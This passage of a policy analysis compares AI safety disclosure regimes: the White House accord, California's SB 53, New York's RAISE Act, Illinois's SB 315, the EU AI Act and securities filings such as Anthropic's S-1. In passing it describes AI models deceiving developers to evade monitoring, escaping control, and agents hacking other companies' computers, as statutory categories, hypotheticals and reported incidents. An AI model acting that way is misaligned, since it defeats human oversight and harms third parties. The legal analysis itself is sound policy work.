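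The outside assessment still adds to the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which contained little on external audit when Stelling and colleagues scored them. The second layer also adds to the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, which didn't mention internal audit.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but they committed to them regardless.

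The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, handles the accord for the government. It has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it has to rely on pressure. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

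Outsiders can at least read the accord, unlike the administration's August framework, because Trump posted it on Truth Social.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3, 2026, the task force met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The first two columns below are based on Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The third is an inference about what the public would see if a company did only what it promised.

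| Deadline | Commitment | What the public would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
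| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports on it |

The companies are also due to deliver cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Semafor, which broke the story, wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems right, because it is easier to tell when a company has broken a promise that has a date. But the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there is also no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. The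 controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has defined.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without any standards to audit against. The board committee could then meet on the same day the standards take effect, when there would be little compliance to review.

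A larger problem is that each company sets its own minimum standards. Suppose one company bans internet access during dangerous tests, while another only requires staff to log it. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls work as intended, and a reader who saw only those conclusions could not tell how different the controls were.

Shared standards could solve this, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop them. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might fill that role. But it isn't operating yet, so the companies will probably write their January standards without it.

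### Is the accord a good start?

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, each will have an external auditor about three months after signing. Legislation would take much longer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The toughest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. But even if Congress passed it today, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, until mid-2028, and Trump opposes federal legislation. For now, the realistic alternative to the accord is no federal requirement.

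Its defenders also value the flexibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions unanswered. The people involved disagree about how much more should follow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", in the words of Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

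The main criticism, from Desai, is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an external auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, and still meet the commitment. Desai's firm would probably benefit from strict rules on who can do the audits, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

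Flexibility is a poor reason to leave independence undefined, though it may justify leaving test methods open. Auditors in finance and cybersecurity have had conflict-of-interest rules for decades, and the White House could have included a paragraph of those rules without causing any delay.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the whole approach. He told NPR, in comments Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The accord provides none of these, although its supporters could reply that it doesn't prevent Congress from adding liability and regulation.

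The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including dates and some concrete tasks, as Wang and colleagues recommended. It does less well on their other two recommendations. It gives the same list to NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, as to OpenAI, which mainly makes models, and it has no equivalent of the six-month public report. Companies can also keep the auditor's findings and the board committee's review private, although outsiders would learn the most from those two documents.

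## What must be disclosed under SB 53 and similar laws?

The White House accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. Since January 1, 2026, however, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, by contrast, a regulator reads a fuller account than the public does.

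Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law mostly turns the voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks into a requirement. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or require companies to get permission before releasing one.

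### Who SB 53 covers

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

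Outsiders may struggle to tell which companies SB 53 covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used and the law creates no public register of covered companies. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company falls under them.

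The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
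- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information already publicly available in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 gives companies a common figure for severe harm, which the public standards lack. Its casualty figure is lower than the ones OpenAI and xAI chose for themselves, so in California both companies have to describe how they assess whether a model could cause harm at this lower level. But the law doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to act, or what the company must then do.

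### What companies have to publish

A large frontier developer's published framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. reducing the risks that the tests reveal
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
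5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff follow the framework
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The verb "approaches" makes these duties fairly weak. A company could probably satisfy the fifth by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. The first doesn't specify a standard, so a company can cite a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. That duty could become stronger if a standards body publishes a real performance standard, because every covered company would then have to explain how it uses that standard.

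The duty to "comply with" the framework is much stronger. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now it risks a penalty, so every definite promise in a framework is also a legal obligation. A company that promises yearly outside reviews, as Anthropic did in the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, violates the law if it skips one.

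Companies can still change what they promised. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This should make it harder to weaken a commitment quietly. But the deadline runs from the change, so the public text can be up to 30 days out of date. A company that releases models weeks apart could relax a threshold, release a model under the new rule, and publish the rule afterward. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the company must follow the old text until then.

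Companies also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Every frontier developer must include the release date, intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 go into far more detail than a summary requires, so a company could publish much less and still comply.

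A company has to publish the report only if it makes the model available to others. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model that it uses only internally or shares with outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it.

### What only the state sees

Models can be dangerous before their release, for example if one evades its developer's monitoring while writing code for the company. To address this, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to confidentially send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they inform the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule.

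The agency also receives reports of critical safety incidents. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

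Companies have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can submit reports too.

The list of reportable incidents has a large gap. Developers don't have to report stolen weights unless someone is hurt. They also don't have to report a model that escapes and breaks into another company's computers, unless it deceived its developer in the way described or caused a catastrophe. This is why an incident in July 2026 fell outside the reporting rules.

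California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or to the summaries on internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report that anonymizes and combines information about incidents, so readers might learn how many occurred but not which companies were involved. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

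### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also can't make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also cover blog posts and interviews.

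An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its biology filters check every conversation, but a software fault has switched them off for some users. If the company had tested the filters properly and had no sign of the fault, the exception would probably apply. If an engineer had reported the fault a week earlier, an executive who hadn't read the report might still have spoken in good faith, but the state could argue that the statement wasn't reasonable.

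SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is the part of the law that most directly addresses whether published information is true, but it does less about omissions. A company can leave out an awkward result as long as the required summaries are complete and the omission doesn't make them misleading. The state would usually need internal records to show that an omission did make them misleading.

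Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The larger company would probably care more about the lawsuit and the documents it would have to hand over than about the fine.

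### How the redaction clause works

Companies can remove passages from the documents they publish under SB 53 if this is necessary for one of these purposes:

- protecting the company's trade secrets
- protecting its cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting US national security
- complying with federal or state law

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of what a company knows about training and testing models could qualify, which makes this the broadest ground. A company can withhold information under any of the five grounds only when doing so is "necessary", so embarrassment and convenience aren't permitted reasons.

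Suppose a company's draft framework gives the exact score at which a biology filter blocks a request. The company can decide for itself that publishing the score would endanger public safety and remove it, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a redaction in advance. In the published version, the company must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal. A note might read, "We have removed the filter's blocking score because attackers could use it to avoid detection." Readers would know what kind of fact was missing and could judge whether the reason made sense.

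The company has to provide this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is sensible when the description would reveal the secret. If a company has found an unpatched security flaw, even the heading of the removed passage might help an attacker. But the company also decides how much it can safely describe, so it could replace a useful explanation with a phrase such as "security-sensitive information".

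Finally, the company has to keep the unredacted information for five years, though it doesn't have to send it to the state. This lets an investigator or court later compare it with the published version, so a company that hides a damaging test result by calling it a trade secret leaves evidence of having done so. That deters companies from misusing redactions, but only if someone has reason to investigate.

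The clause also applies only to information that was originally in the document. Because the law asks for summaries of risk assessments, a company can leave out most of the detail without redacting anything, and it then has nothing to mark or justify. A heavily redacted report may therefore be more informative than a short one with no redactions. Outsiders can at least ask whether security justifies a marked redaction, which they can't do for details the company never included.

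### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it in 2025 than when it was signed. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the earlier version would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities before release and conduct annual reviews, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and follows California's law on most points.

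California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, but the wording of the two laws differs slightly. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. However, the final text of New York's law, in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California only requires one that "describes" how the company "approaches" it. If New York's officials enforce the difference, a vague framework could be legal in California but not in New York. Companies publish their frameworks online, so a more detailed New York version would help readers everywhere.

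New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. California gives them 15 days from discovery. Both laws cover the same narrow set of four incident types.

The bigger difference is that New York creates an office to run the system, inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers have to register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. The office publishes a list of registered companies, so the public can see who accepts that the law covers them. Companies need the office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. The office can also write new rules without the state passing another law. These could require companies to publish more,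 for example about what happened after an incident, but the office isn't obliged to add such requirements.

### Illinois's SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The California and New York laws don't require these audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028.

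The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor with relevant expertise every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The White House accord lacks these independence rules. The Illinois act doesn't expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest.

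The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require auditors to work on its premises, take no notes and sign confidentiality agreements. A ban on notes could make it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test records, so the value of this access may depend on how companies restrict it.

The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with the act's disclosure section, describe any important deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires the company to follow its framework and bans false statements, so the auditor should check the company's public claims against its records. But the audit is mostly a compliance review, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

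The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state, which requires the audit, also gets only a redacted copy even if it asks for the full report, so the private auditor will routinely see more than the state does. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit rules don't entitle officials to any.

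Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This would let a researcher track how a company's reported results change across many models without copying them out by hand.

### The European Union's fuller report

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

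The act gives little detail. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

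Signatories write two main documents, a framework and a report on each model. They give the AI Office the framework without redactions. They also submit each model report, usually by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, with no redactions except those required by national security laws. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and describe the tests and safeguards in enough detail for the AI Office to understand the decision.

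The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require them to describe and justify each redaction. European readers may therefore know less than Californians about what is missing, even though the European regulator knows far more than California's.

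The AI Office can also follow up on what it reads. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ultimately order a company to withdraw the model from the market. The state laws give officials no comparable power over a release. Under the code, qualified outside evaluators should also test new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators.

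The code's incident rules are broader too. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations |
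| What the public sees | Framework, changes with reasons, a report on each new model | Same, plus a list of registered companies | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| What only government sees | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Redactions | Five grounds; company explains them and keeps the original for five years | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the original | Public summaries can omit sensitive material; the AI Office normally sees everything |
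| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but outside testing of most new models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

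For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be about $600 million.

### Does "trust but verify" work?

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi wrote with Singer and others, applies it to SB 53. Under the law, lawmakers trust companies to design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check their claims. Over time, the disclosures should show lawmakers which practices work, helping them write better-informed rules later.

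John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

One objection is that companies write the rules they are held to. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies also weakened the law itself, and that the final deal gave up safety and liability provisions.

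Suppose one company promises not to release a model if attackers get past its biology filter more than 1% of the time. Another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards". Both release models whose filters fail 5% of the time. The first company has broken the law, while the second can argue that it considered its safeguards appropriate. SB 53 therefore gives the first company a reason to replace its number with a vague phrase at the next update. It would have to publish a justification, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

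This matters because most frameworks lacked measurable targets for their safeguards even before they had legal force. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. New York's "in detail" is one answer, but requiring every framework to contain a minimum list of numbers would be better. For example, each company could be required to state the maximum failure rate it allows for its filters, but be free to choose that rate. This would preserve most of the flexibility that Carnegie and Bailey value.

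SB 53 also relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. It doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a company, test a model or demand the unredacted text behind a published report. The office receives summaries that the company writes. The attorney general can investigate, but usually needs some sign of a problem first. Illinois's auditors and Europe's AI Office come closer to verification. The Carnegie report partly acknowledges these limits. It calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough serious incidents are reported to it.

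Some of the Carnegie report's writers have a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the group that wrote the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic. Ball has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves and states that the work came before them. The moves are a reason to look for independent evidence that the approach works, but there isn't much yet because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

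The objection is right that a company can comply with all three state laws while accepting more risk than most people would. But the laws still have some effect. Without SB 53, a company could delete or ignore its framework, and nobody could take it to court for that alone. The law gives outsiders a dated text that the company has to follow, and it requires the company to explain important changes to that text.

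### Enforcement so far

California's biggest case so far against a frontier developer rests on older laws, at least judging by its front page. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

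*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its experimental models. The court hasn't yet decided whether the state's claims are true, and OpenAI's alleged violations of its own commitments have to be checked against the published documents.

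The choice of laws is understandable. Unfair competition law covers all deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the public, while SB 53 offers only fines. The case suggests that SB 53's disclosure duties may prove most useful as a source of evidence, because the state can compare each published safety statement with what the company did.

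California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If the accusation is true, the company's resistance made it hard for even an attorney general with a subpoena to get information that an Illinois auditor would be entitled to see every year.

New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027.

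### Could the federal government override these laws?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order targets state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, for example because it unconstitutionally burdened trade between states.

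Congress could override state laws directly, which is called pre-emption. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts had failed by April 2026. In a policy framework published that March, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace the states' rules. The administration has named New York's RAISE Act as one of the laws that make such a standard necessary.

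*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among states around published safety frameworks and points to further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This convergence weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules, since a company that met New York's incident deadline and passed Illinois's audit would satisfy most of what California requires. It would also make a federal version easier to write.

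Outsiders would lose little if a federal law replaced the state laws with the same duties, but they would again have to rely on what companies chose to publish if it only overrode the state laws. All three states have prepared for a partial replacement by letting companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own, though Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

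SB 53 has a less visible weakness that doesn't depend on Congress. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. An agency buying AI models could therefore include a secrecy clause that prevents a company from publishing part of its transparency report. Such contracts are often confidential, so the public might not learn which clause was responsible.

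## What would disclosure on the model of securities law add?

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue an AI company for penalties over a false safety statement. When a company sells shares to the American public, its investors can also sue over false statements, and an outside auditor eventually has to test the internal controls behind its accounts. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met one of its own risk thresholds.

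### How securities law makes private facts public

Before selling shares to the public, a company has to file a registration statement with the SEC. Most American companies use Form S-1, which includes the company's accounts, a description of its business and a section on the main risks of investing, called "risk factors". SEC staff can ask for changes, but they don't confirm that the contents are true. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Once listed, the company publishes quarterly and annual reports, plus a short Form 8-K after certain major events.

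Whether a company has to disclose a fact usually depends on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court didn't want a lower standard because nervous companies might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

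In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was holding merger talks when it was. If an AI company saw a 30% chance that a failed safety test would delay its next model by a year, and that model would bring in half the company's revenue, the possible delay would probably be material.

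A company can still keep quiet about some material facts. The Court said in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. That duty can come from a form that requires the fact, or from an earlier statement that would mislead investors without it.

Investors who bought shares under a registration statement can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, they usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Employees can also report suspected violations to the SEC.

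Two court decisions are especially relevant to AI safety. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting privacy failures as only a possibility after it had found a privacy flaw in Google+. So a company can't safely write that its safeguards "may" fail when it knows they already have. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. A company's judgment that a model falls below a risk threshold is an opinion, so publishing it without mentioning that most of the company's own biologists disagreed could be misleading.

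### Reporting incidents within four days

In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require listed companies to describe in each annual report how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work. Companies must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The filing covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would make it harder to respond.

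A company can postpone the report only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, with limited extensions. SB 53, by contrast, lets companies make their own redactions on similar grounds.

The SEC's rules would cover a material theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. But the SEC's rules define an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, so a developer might have nothing to report if its model escaped its test environment and broke into someone else's computers. An AI version of the rules would need a definition that also includes harm to others and serious failures of safeguards.

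### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on October 26, devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also treats its views on safety as a business risk, because they could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026).

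Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

Anthropic's safety policy treats the same process, AI speeding up AI research, as a danger and sets a threshold for it. A company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

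*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing's passage on this subject. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and how fast its work as a whole was advancing, not on the abilities of its current models.

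The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the card would have missed the more important finding. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

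This is good evidence that securities law can bring out safety information. A company has strong reasons to correct its filing quickly while it is selling shares. The November 2 change replaced a hypothetical risk with an admitted fact, which is what the Alphabet decision encourages. SB 53 doesn't clearly require a company to announce a finding about models that don't exist yet.

The filing gave readers the conclusion without enough evidence to check it. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen unpublished data and thought an earlier public report had understated the acceleration. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts because the company had redacted them.

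The same finding might also have come out later if Anthropic had already been a listed company. Listed companies have no general duty to announce every material fact immediately, and Form 8-K has no item for AI safety thresholds. Anthropic could probably have waited for its next quarterly report.

### Which AI companies are listed?

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, passing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated May 20. Because xAI is part of SpaceX, investors judge the materiality of an xAI safety problem against a business that also includes rockets and satellites, so a problem that would be material for xAI alone might not be for SpaceX. The same applies to Google DeepMind within Alphabet.

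OpenAI isn't listed. It submitted confidential draft paperwork to the SEC in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it doesn't have to publish a registration statement until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). By December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

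Until it lists its shares, OpenAI is exempt from most of these duties, including the annual report and Form 8-K. The ban on securities fraud still applies when it sells shares privately, but that mainly protects the buyers. A company could avoid the public reports indefinitely by raising money from a small number of private investors.

### Why a danger to the public may not be material

Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts the company. The expected loss to shareholders is $100 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which a reasonable investor might ignore. The expected death toll is 100. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so the test in *Basic* underweights the worst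 outcomes.

Smaller harms can also fall below the materiality threshold. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so a $50 million loss to other people would equal about 0.3% of that. But an incident with small direct losses may still be material to investors if it could lead to a ban, a wave of lawsuits or the loss of major customers. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably makes more incidents material to it than to a company without that reputation.

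Anthropic's legal form offers only limited help. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Shareholders who dislike what they read in the filings can also do little except sell, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust generally elects most of the board.

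Vague promises are another weakness. Courts often dismiss claims based on phrases like "committed to safety" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Federal law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if meaningful warnings accompany them, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering. A company that lists many risks and makes few specific commitments is therefore hard to sue, which gives its lawyers a reason to write disclosures that way.

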